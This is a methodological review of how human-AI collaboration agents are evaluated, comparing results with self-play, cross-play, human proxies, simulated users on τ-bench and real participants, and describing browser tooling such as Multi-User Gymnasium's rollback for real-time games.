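Two studies from May 2026 tested new methods with agents, human proxies and people. Kang and colleagues' method, state blocking, produces varied partners by penalising them for coming close to particular situations in the game, such as standing in a certain spot. The partners have to find detours, and the final agent trains with them and with copies of itself. In the human study, 40 participants each played 35 one-minute games, one for each combination of seven methods and five kitchens, without knowing which method they were playing with.

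State blocking ranked first in all five kitchens, both with the human proxy and with people. The order of the other methods is less stable. The table shows six methods' cross-play scores, averaged over the kitchens, alongside the number of soups each method delivered per game with people.

| Method | Cross-play points | Soups per game with people |
|---|---|---|
| State blocking | 279 | 2.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 224 | 1.4 |
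| Self-play | 154 | 1.2 |
| GAMMA (partners from a generative model of behaviour) | 153 | 1.4 |
| E3T (partners that sometimes move at random) | 126 | 2.6 |
| MEP (a population rewarded for variety) | 108 | 2.1 |

E3T and MEP have the lowest cross-play scores but came second and third with people. Across the six methods, the rank correlation between cross-play scores and scores with people is about 0.03. Scores in the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen are high enough to distort the averages, but Fictitious Co-Play still beats both methods in cross-play when that kitchen is excluded. E3T may rank higher with people than in cross-play because its random moves prepare an agent for an unreliable human partner without aligning its conventions with those of agents from other training runs.

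The low human score for Fictitious Co-Play may also reflect how Kang and colleagues built their version of it. They used ten training runs and 30 million steps of practice, whereas Strouse and colleagues used 32 runs and a billion steps.

In *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) train an agent to switch between a handful of learned skills according to how its partner behaves. It outscored three other methods in every kitchen, both when partnered with separately trained agents and when partnered with a human proxy. With people, it also outscored HiPT, an earlier skill-switching method, in every kitchen. In Coordination Ring, for example, it averaged 60 points to HiPT's 46.

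This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds. Ahmad and colleagues recruited 25 people and analysed the 19 who completed both sessions, but tested only two of the four methods with them. Fictitious Co-Play, one of the two methods left out, had beaten HiPT in all five kitchens with the proxy. The human study therefore shows that the new method beats HiPT, but not that it beats its closest rival. The proxy also poorly predicted which kitchens would produce higher scores with people. Both methods scored higher in Cramped Room than in Asymmetric Advantages with the proxy, but much lower in Cramped Room than in Asymmetric Advantages with people.

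In both 2026 studies, the method that did best with artificial partners also did best with people. But each winner was the researchers' own method and had a clear lead, which is the easiest case for tests with artificial partners to get right. The evidence is much weaker for methods that perform similarly, which developers often have to choose between.

### When an artificial partner makes the agent look worse

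In most of these studies agents did better with copies of themselves than with people, but they can do better with people when the partner's role is difficult. *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration* (Lin, Tomlin and colleagues, 2023) presents three tasks in which two or more parties have to pool information through conversation. In one, an assistant with a database of sights and restaurants plans a day out for a user whose preferences it can learn only by talking. The score depends on how close the final plan is to the best possible one. Pairs of people reached about 90% of the maximum on this task.

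Thirteen participants held 77 conversations with GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, as the assistant. These pairs scored lower than pairs of people. When GPT-3 also played the user, scores fell further and conversations grew longer. Lin and colleagues suggest that people made up for some of the assistant's failures by volunteering relevant facts and redirecting the conversation when it went wrong. The difference in length is less certain because participants were told to accept the best available plan if the assistant kept repeating itself, which cut some of their conversations short.

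GPT-3 also took over partly finished conversations between people. In the planning task, it did better when it received more of the human conversation. Even when it only had to make the final proposal, it fell well short of people, so poor conversation was not its only problem. Varying the point at which a model takes over is a useful way to tell a failure to gather information from a failure to use it.

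GPT-3 is far behind current models, and a modern simulated user would be less likely to derail a conversation. But the same problem can occur with a newer model, because J(agent, partner) falls when either side plays badly. A good agent can therefore get a low score when its artificial partner is weak.

### A sequence of tests

Cheap tests can come first, provided that the developer knows what a failure at each stage means.

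1. **Self-play.** If an agent fails with a copy of itself in a game where both players have the same role, it probably cannot do the task, and testing with people would be a waste of their time. When the roles differ, as in the planning task, the copy may simply be a bad user. Replacing it with a person or a better simulated user for a few sessions would settle the question.

2. **Cross-play.** An agent that passes self-play but fails with agents from other runs has learned a private convention. This is a reason to vary its training partners, but a poor reason to discard it. A developer who kept only the three best methods in Kang and colleagues' cross-play test would have dropped the two that came second and third with people.

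3. **A human proxy.** A failure here can be the agent's fault or the proxy's. Training another agent directly with the test proxy, as Carroll and colleagues did, gives an estimate of the best score possible with it. If that score is also low, the proxy needs repair. If it is high, the agent cannot cope with some of the behaviour the proxy learned from people.

4. **People.** If an agent passes the other tests and fails here, people are doing something that none of the artificial partners did. Recordings of the games can show what it was, and the developer can build a new test partner that does the same. It also helps to know how people score alone. A team that scores less than one person cooking alone has an agent that gets in the way. If the score is good but people dislike the agent, more training for points may not help.

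The agents chosen for the last stage, play with people, should include some with middling results, because a study of only the top performers cannot show whether the earlier tests were a good basis for choosing agents. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) follows this approach in Hanabi. The researchers had every pair of agents play together, calculated several measures for each agent, and then chose a smaller group to play with people. The group included a program that picks its moves at random.

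## Checking simulated users against real people

Researchers can check simulated users the way game researchers checked human proxies, by comparing an agent's results with simulated users to its results with real people. Two 2026 studies did this with τ-bench's customer-service tasks. In both, the agent generally succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. But one study found that on the hardest tasks, the agent did worse with simulated customers.

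### How simulated customers behave

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. Three separate groups of people each worked through all 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. The participants were adults in the United States on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each read the customer's instructions, chatted with the agent, typed a stop command when the task seemed finished, and filled in a survey. The 31 simulated users did the same tasks. Most were general-purpose language models, and four were smaller models that developers had fine-tuned to act like users or sound human.

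The researchers compared people and simulated users along four dimensions of behaviour.

| Dimension | What the software counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length and variety of messages, polite words, bare acknowledgements, dashes | 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, against 29.0% of people's |
| Information pattern | Length of the first message, share of all words in the first two messages, order numbers and similar details | UserLM-8B, a fine-tuned model, gave 4.8 such details per message, against 2.6 for people |
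| Clarification | Hedges, expressions of certainty, questions, pushback | GPT-4o hedged in 14.6% of messages, against 7.3% for people |
| Reaction to errors | Signs of emotion, accusations, changes of approach | GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of messages, against 8.4% for people |

Individual conversations show the same differences. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and zip code, a participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. Later it confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in one message. GPT-4o finished in three turns, while the participant took eight.

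Most of the counts come from matching words and phrases, so they are approximate. The software counts "instead" as a change of approach even when the agent has made no mistake, which makes the fourth dimension the least reliable.

### Computing the User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine these counts with two other measures in the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. For each behaviour, they compare the simulated user's figure M with the human figure H using the Dice coefficient:

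Dice = 100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

Polite words appeared in 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 15.3% of people's, so the score for politeness is 100 × (2 × 15.3) / (49.0 + 15.3) = 47.6. Very short messages made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 6.7. Identical figures score 100. Each dimension's score is the average of the scores for its behaviours.

The score for each behaviour depends only on the ratio between the simulated user's rate and the human rate. GPT-4o hedges twice as often as people do, so it loses 33 points. A simulated user that made accusations in 1% of its messages when people did so in 0.5% would also lose 33 points, although the difference is one message in 200. The score for reactions to errors averages just three behaviours, some of them rare, so a few messages can change it a lot.

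The second component is the survey, in which participants report whether the agent completed the task, how efficient it was, whether it asked too many questions, how much effort answering them took, how human it seemed, how smoothly the conversation went, how good it was overall, and whether they would use it again. A language model answers the same questions about the same conversations. The researchers rescale every answer to run from 0 to 1, then calculate the score as 1 minus the average absolute difference between the model's answers and people's. GPT-5.1 was much more generous than people. On the three-point question about how human the agent seemed, its answers were 1.11 points higher on average. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had succeeded.

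The third ingredient is calibration error, the average gap between the agent's success with simulated users and with people across groups of tasks of similar difficulty:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) · |s_b − h_b|

Here n_b is the number of tasks in group b, N is the total number of tasks, and s_b and h_b are the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people. Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five groups by the agent's average success over all the simulated users.

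The index is the plain average of the four dimension scores, the survey score and 100 × (1 − calibration error). DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest:

(45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 74.3 + 88.1) / 6 = 76.0

Comparing the three groups of people with each other in the same way gives a score of 92.7, which is a realistic ceiling for simulated users. Newer models did not reliably come closer to it. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

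A developer who only wants to predict success rates should look at calibration error separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 0.081, the same as between two groups of people, although its index was only 60.3. GPT-5.1 had a higher index, 73.5, but a worse calibration error, 0.172. Two groups of people differ by 0.081 largely because the same task can go well for one person and badly for another, so a simulated user with a calibration error of 0.10 is close to the best this measure allows.

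### Success rates and customers' own judgements

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of sessions with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulated users, succeeding in up to 77.8% of sessions. Zhou and colleagues argue that simulated users create an "easy mode" because they supply all the information early and stay cooperative when the agent makes mistakes. That is plausible, but the study does not show which differences in behaviour raise the success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behaviour was among the least human, yet its calibration error was as low as that between groups of people.

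The agent did worse with all four fine-tuned models than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions. One model sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

The survey answers can also be used to check τ-bench's automatic score. Participants reported success in 70.6% of the sessions that scored 0, and failure or only partial success in 33% of the sessions that scored 1, so they were about equally likely to report success whichever score the session received. Correct refusals explain some of the mismatch. When participants said that a policy had blocked their request and that the agent had explained this clearly, 81% of the sessions scored 1, although the participants did not get what they had asked for.

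Zhou and colleagues conclude that the automatic score misses much of what users care about. Their data support this for the quality of the service, because users rated efficiency and the other qualities nearly the same whichever score the agent received. The mismatch between user ratings and the automatic score is weaker evidence that the score is wrong about outcomes, because a customer can leave satisfied without knowing that the agent ordered the wrong keyboard. The database check is meant to catch such errors.

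### Faults that a realistic simulated user can hide

A simulated user can resemble people on average and still be useless for a test. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* by planting faults in simulated users. They took real sessions in which people and agents built things such as web apps and games, and replayed each one with a simulated user in the person's place, then again with one of ten deliberate faults added. One faulty user approved broken work, another pursued the wrong goal, and another was too lenient with one particular agent. A measure of simulator quality counted as detecting a fault if it reliably scored the faulty replays lower than the originals without the fault.

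The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none of the ten faults. Three other published sets of measures detected five or six each. None of the four detected the favouritism, although it changed the agents' ranking. These sessions are unlike τ-bench's short service tasks, so the index may do better on those tasks, where Zhou and colleagues developed it. But it compares average behaviour across many conversations, and a simulated user that asks for the wrong thing in a human-sounding way will not change those averages much.

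Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose three checks instead:

1. whether simulated users rank agents in the same order as a trusted reference
2. whether simulated users as a population behave like real ones
3. whether each simulated user keeps the goal, requirements and manner of the person it stands for

Together, the three checks caught all ten faults. But the same team chose the faults and designed the checks, and they counted a fault as caught if any one of their measures responded to it. One fault, cutting sessions short, improved some scores because the normal simulated user talked for longer than real users did. None of the six simulated users they compared came first on all three checks.

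### The same tasks with more varied people

Seshadri and colleagues used fewer tasks and a wider range of participants. Their agent was GPT-4o. To choose tasks, they ran each of τ-bench's shop tasks five times with GPT-4o playing both the agent and the customer. They grouped the tasks by success rate and took three from each of the six levels, from 0% to 100%. One of the 18 tasks, at the 80% level, is a variant of the Rossi task. They removed names and character notes such as "detail-oriented" from the instructions so that these would not influence anyone's behaviour.

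The participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Most groups had about 40 people, and each participant did four tasks. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), in three age bands. Calibration error here is in percentage points.

| Group | Success with people | Calibration error |
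|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| Standard American English, 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| AAVE, 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The difference remained clear after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. With AAVE speakers, the agent more often took the right kind of action but got the details wrong, such as by choosing the wrong item. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

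Changing the simulated user could move the same agent's score by 9 points, and the gap between the two dialect groups is only slightly larger, at about 11 points.

The study does not show that dialect itself caused the gap. All the AAVE speakers were Black and all the Standard American English speakers were White, and the two groups' messages were similar in length and politeness. A high calibration error often just reflects low success with that group, because every row uses the same simulated results. Chance also adds to the error, because the formula ignores the direction of each gap and so random gaps never cancel out. This affects small groups most, such as the oldest AAVE group, which had only 22 people.

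Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people, and judged who was at fault. With simulated customers, the agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the failures and the customer alone in 40.0%. With real people, the agent alone was at fault in 24.5% and the customer alone in 62.2%. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would learn mostly about the agent's mistakes in carrying out clear requests, and much less about how it handles customers who leave something out or misunderstand a reply.

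### Why the hardest tasks looked too hard

On the hardest tasks, where all five simulated runs had failed, American participants succeeded 30.8% of the time. On tasks where 60% of simulated runs had succeeded, they succeeded 39.0% of the time. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users underestimate the agent's performance on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderately difficult ones. Zhou and colleagues report that simulated users generally overestimate performance.

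On the 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with simulated customers, a result of how the researchers chose the tasks, and 45.2% of the time with American participants. These overall averages do not conflict. The apparent conflict comes from splitting the tasks by difficulty. The agent's success rate with people cannot fall below a simulated rate of 0% or rise above one of 100%, so some underestimation on the hardest tasks and overestimation on the easiest is built into the design.

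Five runs are also too few to measure a task's difficulty well. Suppose people and simulated customers behaved exactly alike, and the agent's true success rate on a task was 20%. The agent would still fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), which would put the task on the hardest level. In new sessions with people, the agent would succeed 20% of the time, so the simulated customers would seem to have underestimated it. This is regression to the mean. When researchers select tasks for an extreme result, part of that result is luck, which does not carry over to the next measurement.

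The effect depends on whether the simulated success rates came from the same runs used to sort the tasks. The published figures indicate that they did. The gaps on the two levels are 30.8 − 0 = 30.8 and 60 − 39.0 = 21.0. Their average is 25.9, which matches the figure Seshadri and colleagues give for the two levels together.

The size of the effect can be estimated. If true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a task with k successes in five runs has an expected true rate of

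(k + 1) / 7

This gives 14% for the hardest level, 57% for the 60% level, and 86% for the easiest level. A perfect simulated user would therefore show a calibration error of about 8.6 points in this design, even with unlimited participants. The reported error for American participants was 15.1 points.

Regression to the mean could account for about 14 of the 30.8 points on the hardest level, a little under half, and at most 3 of the 21 points on the 60% level. The result does not depend much on assuming an even spread. A spread fitted to GPT-4o's original τ-bench results (61% on one attempt and at most 25% on eight in a row) gives 13% and 60%.

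The overestimation on moderate tasks looks real, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' findings. The remaining underestimation on the hardest level may be real too, but that level has only three tasks, and one task that people handle well could account for it. Researchers can keep luck in the simulated runs from distorting the comparison by sorting tasks with one set of runs and measuring simulated success with another. Zhou and colleagues' method is less affected by luck because it averages difficulty over all their simulated users, so chance results from any one of them matter little.

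### Attempts at repair

Zhou and colleagues tried to make a simulated user behave more like a person by changing its prompt. Drawing on their own findings, they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. Across 50 tasks, polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But hedging rose from 7% to 13% of messages, further from the 6% for people, and emotion did not increase. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

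The index fell partly because its formula is sensitive to small changes in rare behaviour. The share of emotional messages dropped from 1.3%, which matched real people, to 0.7%, and this alone lowered the Dice score for emotion from 100 to 70. The rise in calibration error is stronger evidence that the prompt failed.

Seshadri and colleagues tried a narrower change, telling the simulated customer to use polite words at most once or twice in a conversation. Calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. When the researchers sorted the tasks again using the new runs, 11 of the 18 moved to a different level, which they took as evidence that difficulty depends on the prompt. But repeating the five runs with the old prompt would probably have moved as many. If true success rates are spread evenly, a task has about a 37% chance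 of getting the same number of successes in both sets of five runs, so about 11 of 18 should move by chance. The changes in calibration error depend on the same re-sorting, so they may also be due to chance. In another test, the researchers gave the simulated customer a name and city from one of the three other countries. The error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants and rose by 8.6 for Kenyans, but these changes may be due to chance for the same reason.

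A second approach is to fine-tune the user simulator on messages from real users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of one assistant with different simulators, then had 283 people compare them on writing tasks. The copy trained with a fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the original assistant, while the copy trained with a model that was only prompted to play a user won 50.6%, which is no clear gain.

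An automatic test with the prompted user would have missed this difference. The two trained copies scored 88.7 and 88.5 out of 100 with that user, but 82.5 and 72.9 with the fine-tuned user. Game researchers had the same problem when they tested agents with partners too similar to those used in training.

A fine-tuned simulated user that is good for training may still be a poor τ-bench customer. UserLM-8B, whose recipe Suh and colleagues followed, had an index of only 62.0 on τ-bench. It learned from open-ended chats, where users don't have to follow a page of instructions about an order. Fine-tuning may also help simulated users judge the agent. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found that, in 909 conversations about maths tutoring and writing documents, trained simulated users' ratings followed real users' ratings more closely than prompted models' ratings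 did.

A third approach is to copy particular people. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and built a "digital twin" of each from their answers to a long questionnaire. The twins matched their originals well on whether to buy, with an F1 score of 0.9 (a measure that combines false alarms and misses), but only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product. The F1 score is less impressive if most people bought something, because twins that always bought would score 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of people who bought. That comes to 0.9 when p is 82%.

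*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a more elaborate repair for τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program that invents personas. Each version of the program goes through the same cycle:

1. The program writes several personas for a task, such as a distracted commuter or a customer who worries about privacy. The customer's goal stays the same.
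2. A simulated user plays each persona with a fixed agent.
3. A classifier estimates how human each conversation looks from 19 measures of behaviour. A second score reflects how much of the range of human behaviour the personas cover, so the program cannot succeed by making every customer angry.
4. The language model reads the scores and some of the conversations, then edits the program.

The human examples for the customer-service tasks are Zhou and colleagues' 495 conversations. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the simulated user, the new personas raised the average score over the four dimensions of behaviour from 50.8 to 68.3 on the shop tasks, compared with 87.8 for people. Sixteen people also read 87 conversations and judged whether the customer was a person or a bot. They took the new personas for people 80.4% of the time, real participants 80.0%, and the default simulated user 46.5%.

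That is good evidence that the personas sound human, but not that an agent succeeds as often with them as with people. The paper's version of the index also leaves out calibration error and survey ratings.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* also includes a live study, but it tests an agent trained with the personas. The study compared two versions of the agent, one fine-tuned on conversations with the default simulated user and the other on a mixture that included the new personas. In 239 chats with 36 people, the first succeeded 29.5% of the time and the second 36.4%. The difference is 6.9 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of "+23%". Treating the chats as independent gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −5 to +19 points. Comparing the versions within each task gives a stronger result, with the odds of success about twice as high for the second.

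The drop in success rate from simulated users to real people was much larger than the difference between the two versions. Both versions had solved at least 65% of the test tasks with the default simulated user. Some of the drop may come from the set-up of the live study, which used only some of the tasks, revealed facts to participants a few at a time, and ended any chat in which a reply took more than 90 seconds.

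### Limits of the two τ-bench studies

The participants were playing customers from written instructions. Someone who skims the instructions may forget to mention the thermostat, but someone who has the wrong thermostat at home is less likely to forget. Since participants caused most of the failures that Seshadri and colleagues examined with people, some of the gap between people and simulated users may come from how well they follow written instructions. Real customers also have reasons to be patient or impatient that role-players lack.

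Zhou and colleagues screened out some careless role-playing by having GPT-5 rate each session, partly on how well the participant had followed the instructions, and keeping only the sessions that passed. On 51 sessions that one of the researchers had also judged, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that the researcher considered good. Screening like this may remove people whose behaviour is odd but realistic, and it makes the remaining participants more like simulated users, which would shrink the measured gap between the two groups.

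Each study also had people work with only one agent, so neither shows whether simulated users rank *agents* correctly. Simulated users would get the ranking wrong if, for example, they mainly helped agents that never ask questions. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and five simulated users kept nearly the same order on the index. But the human conversations still came from sessions with GPT-5.2.

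Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some τ-bench tasks have faulty instructions or scoring. Real and simulated customers faced the same faults, so a comparison between the two success rates is more reliable than either rate alone. The faults could still distort the comparison, because people and language models may read an ambiguous instruction differently, and the database check accepts only one reading. Corrected tasks have been available since March 2026, and new comparisons should use them.

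### Combining simulation with a smaller human study

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks. The problems described above suggest some additions.

1. **Run the broad comparison with several simulated users.** Every agent does every task several times, with simulated users from at least two model families. If two agents change places when the simulated user changes, simulation has not settled which is better. The developer should also read some conversations for faults that averages hide, such as a customer who approves the wrong item.

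2. **Choose tasks for people.** The human set should include every domain and a mix of easy, moderate and hard tasks. Difficulty should come from runs that play no other part in the analysis, averaged over the simulated users. Within each domain and level of difficulty, the choice should be random. Picking only the tasks on which simulated users disagree would find problems faster, but the results would not represent the whole benchmark.

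3. **Have people work with more than one agent.** These should include the agents that the decision is about, plus at least one that did clearly worse in simulation. Participants should get the same instructions as the simulated users, and the automatic score should stay the same. A short survey adds their own view of the outcome.

4. **Correct the success rates.** For each agent, the tasks that people repeated show how far simulation was off, and the developer can apply that difference to the full set:

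   estimated success with people = S_all + (H_sub − S_sub)

The estimated success rate with people on the full benchmark is S_all + (H_sub − S_sub), where S_all is the success rate with simulated users on all tasks, and H_sub and S_sub are the success rates with people and with simulated users on the repeated tasks. For example, if an agent scores 75% on all tasks in simulation, and scores 72% in simulation and 60% with people on the repeated tasks, the estimate is 75 + (60 − 72) = 63%. If the developer repeated relatively more tasks from some groups than from others, the averages for the repeated tasks need to be weighted to match the mix of tasks in the full benchmark.

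5. **Check the ranking.** Kendall's rank correlation is the number of pairs of agents in the same order in both tests, minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the number of pairs. Four agents make six pairs, so one reversed pair gives (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. The developer also needs to know which pair it is. A reversal between two weak agents changes nothing, but one between the two best decides which agent to release, and in that case the human result should count, provided the difference is larger than chance would produce. If the ranking fails more widely, the human conversations can help to repair the simulated user. The developer then has to test the repaired version on conversations with different people and tasks.

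## Running real-time tasks in the browser

Researchers who want people at home to play a fast game with a trained agent have to deal with delays on the participants' internet connections. A customer typing to an agent will hardly notice an extra fifth of a second, but in *Overcooked*, where both cooks move several times a second, that delay can make them collide.

Multi-User Gymnasium (MUG) is free software for running such experiments. It turns a game written in Python, the language most researchers use to train agents, into a web page where people play with an agent or with each other. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) describes how MUG works and reports tests of it with people.

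### Where the delay comes from

Earlier platforms run the game on a server and use the participant's browser only to display it and send input. The online demo of Overcooked-AI works this way, as do three platforms that are more general. *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* (Taylor, Nissen and colleagues, 2021) introduced HIPPO Gym, in which one person teaches an agent by demonstration or feedback. *CrowdPlay* (Gerstgrasser, Trivedi and Parkes) introduced a platform for recording many people's play, but the platform lost its maintainers in 2025. *SHARPIE* (Aydın, Godin-Dubois and colleagues, 2025) aims to support a wider range of interactions, such as handing control back and forth.

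At every step of the game, the server goes through the same cycle:

1. Collect each person's latest key press and compute the agent's action.
2. Apply the actions and work out the new state of the game.
3. Send the new state, or a picture of it, to each browser.
4. Wait until the next step is due.

Multi-User Gymnasium's *Server Mode* guide gives typical round-trip times of 20 to 50 milliseconds within a region and 100 to 500 or more between countries. At 30 steps per second, a participant abroad could be 3 to 15 steps behind. The agent runs on the server, so it doesn't have this delay.

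Suppose a round trip between the browser and the server takes 200 milliseconds, and the agent turns towards the pot. The person sees the turn after 100 milliseconds, and their key press takes another 100 to reach the server. At ten steps per second, the agent has taken two more steps by then, even if the person reacts instantly. The person may walk into a square that the agent has already taken, and the points lost to the delay look like poor coordination.

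A key press can also arrive too late for its time step. Some platforms wait for everyone's input before advancing the game, which slows it to the pace of the worst connection. Others substitute a default action, usually standing still, so the player appears in the recording to hesitate even though they did not.

Delay can distort comparisons as well as lower scores. Participants who live far from the server will seem like worse partners. An agent that relies on close timing will lose more points than one that keeps out of its partner's way, so two agents could swap ranks because of where the participants live.

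*NiceWebRL* (Carvalho, Goddla and colleagues, 2025) hides the network delay by computing possible outcomes in advance. The server computes the result of each action the person could take, including the agent's response, and sends all the results to the browser. When the person presses a key, the browser immediately shows the matching result. But the next batch takes a full round trip to arrive. With ten steps per second and a 200-millisecond round trip, the server would have to prepare at least two steps ahead, and *Overcooked*'s six actions give 6² = 36 possible sequences. The method quickly becomes impractical for games with more actions or with two people.

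### Moving the game into the browser

MUG's preferred method is to run the game on the participant's computer. The browser downloads Pyodide, a version of Python that works inside a web page, along with the game's code and the trained agent. With one person and one agent, every step then happens locally, so the connection no longer affects play. The server only supplies the files and stores the data.

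Tasks that run in the browser are slow to start. Multi-User Gymnasium's *Browser-Side Execution* guide gives a loading time of 30 to 90 seconds. The game's own code also has to be plain Python, and the agent must be small enough to run in a browser. An agent that needs a graphics processor has to stay on a server, and a game that hides information from players should too. For example, to run Hanabi locally, each browser would need to hold both players' cards, and a participant who knew where to look could read their own hand.

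McDonald and Gonzalez also released CoGrid, a library for building games on a grid. Training needs speed, whereas a browser needs simple code, so researchers have often written each game twice. Any difference between the versions would mean the agent trained on a slightly different game from the one people play. CoGrid uses the same rules for a fast version for training and a plain version for the browser. On a graphics card, its version of *Overcooked* reached 5.6 million steps per second across 1,024 simultaneous games. The plain version runs at about 450 steps per second, which is more than enough for a person playing at 30.

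### Rollback

Running the game locally does not remove the delay between two people, because each browser still needs the other person's key presses. Waiting for them before every step would bring back the problem. MUG instead uses rollback, a technique from online fighting games. Both browsers start the game from the same random seed and send each other their players' inputs. Multi-User Gymnasium's *Quick Start* guide describes the procedure in five steps:

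1. The browser applies its own player's input immediately.
2. It predicts the other player's input, usually by repeating the last one it received.
3. It computes and shows the next step, and later receives the real input.
4. It compares the real input with the prediction.
5. If they differ, it returns to the last state confirmed by both players' inputs, replays the steps since then with the correct input, and catches up with the present.

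Suppose a game runs at ten steps per second, and an input takes 200 milliseconds, or two steps, to travel from one browser to the other. Ben is walking left along a counter, and Ana is walking left behind him with one empty square between them. At step 5, Ben stops.

| Step | What Ben does | What Ana's browser does | What Ana sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Walks left | Predicts "left" | Both cooks in the right place |
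| 5 | Stands still | Predicts "left" | Ben one square too far along |
| 6 | Stands still | Predicts "left" | Ben two squares too far along, and herself in the square where he is really standing |
| 7 | Stands still | Receives Ben's input for step 5, returns to the end of step 4, replays steps 5 and 6, then runs step 7 | Ben jumps back two squares and Ana jumps back one |

In the replay, Ben blocks Ana's second move, so the correction shifts her own cook as well as his. Her browser now predicts that Ben remains still in step 6. This prediction is correct, so the next input to arrive causes no further jump.

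Input delay makes such corrections smaller. Each browser holds its own player's key presses for a few steps before using them, which gives them time to reach the other side. After a wrong prediction, the number of steps to replay is

r = max(0, ⌈d / Δ⌉ − k),

where d is the one-way travel time, Δ is the length of a step, k is the input delay in steps, and the brackets mean rounding up. Ana's browser had to replay 2 steps because d was 200 milliseconds, Δ was 100 and k was 0. Setting k to 2 would have prevented the jump but made both players' controls feel a fifth of a second slow. At 30 steps per second, the same connection with MUG's default input delay of two steps would require replays of 6 − 2 = 4 steps, within the default limit of eight. The example is a harsh one, since the guide recommends rollback for round trips of up to about 150 milliseconds and this one takes 400.

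Rollback requires the game to be deterministic, meaning that the same starting state, random seed and inputs always produce the same result. The game's code must also be able to save and restore the complete state, including what each cook is holding, how long the soup has left, and the position of the random-number generator. If the code leaves anything out, the games in the two browsers can diverge without the participants knowing. MUG's browsers exchange short fingerprints of the game state, which can reveal this divergence.

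Even when everything works, a player may briefly see things that never happened, such as an onion dropping into a pot and vanishing. MUG can slide the cooks to their correct positions over 300 milliseconds instead of making them jump, as in Multi-User Gymnasium's *Slime Volleyball* example. This looks better but leaves the picture slightly wrong for longer. Testers should save the number and size of the corrections with each recording, because a move that looks senseless in the corrected game may have been a sensible response to what the player saw.

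Rollback can also create an unfair comparison. A person playing with an agent in the browser has instant controls, while a pair of people may have an input delay and occasional jumps. A study that compares the two should give the person with the agent the same input delay.

### From arrival to payment

Besides playing the game, participants complete consent forms, read instructions and answer questionnaires. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, had to build a platform for all of these steps just for *Overcooked* before testing their agents with 130 people. Multi-User Gymnasium (MUG) provides the steps as "scenes" that a researcher can arrange in a fixed or random order. MUG's two-person *Overcooked* example uses the following settings.

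| Stage | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Chrome or Safari only, with a delay to the server of at most 200 milliseconds | Turns away people whose game would run badly |
| Tutorial | Practice with the controls | Keeps early mistakes out of the data |
| Waiting room | Up to five minutes | Ends the wait if nobody else arrives |
| Matching | In order of arrival, but only if the round trip between the two browsers is at most 100 milliseconds | Keeps corrections small |
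| Play | Five games of 45 seconds in one of the five standard kitchens, chosen at random | Spreads pairs across the kitchens |
| Partner leaves | A message and a completion code | Lets the remaining person claim payment |

The example's input delay of three steps is long enough for connections within the 100-millisecond limit. A 100-millisecond round trip means about 50 milliseconds each way, or two steps after rounding up, so an input normally arrives before the other browser needs it. Rollback then only has to handle the occasional late input.

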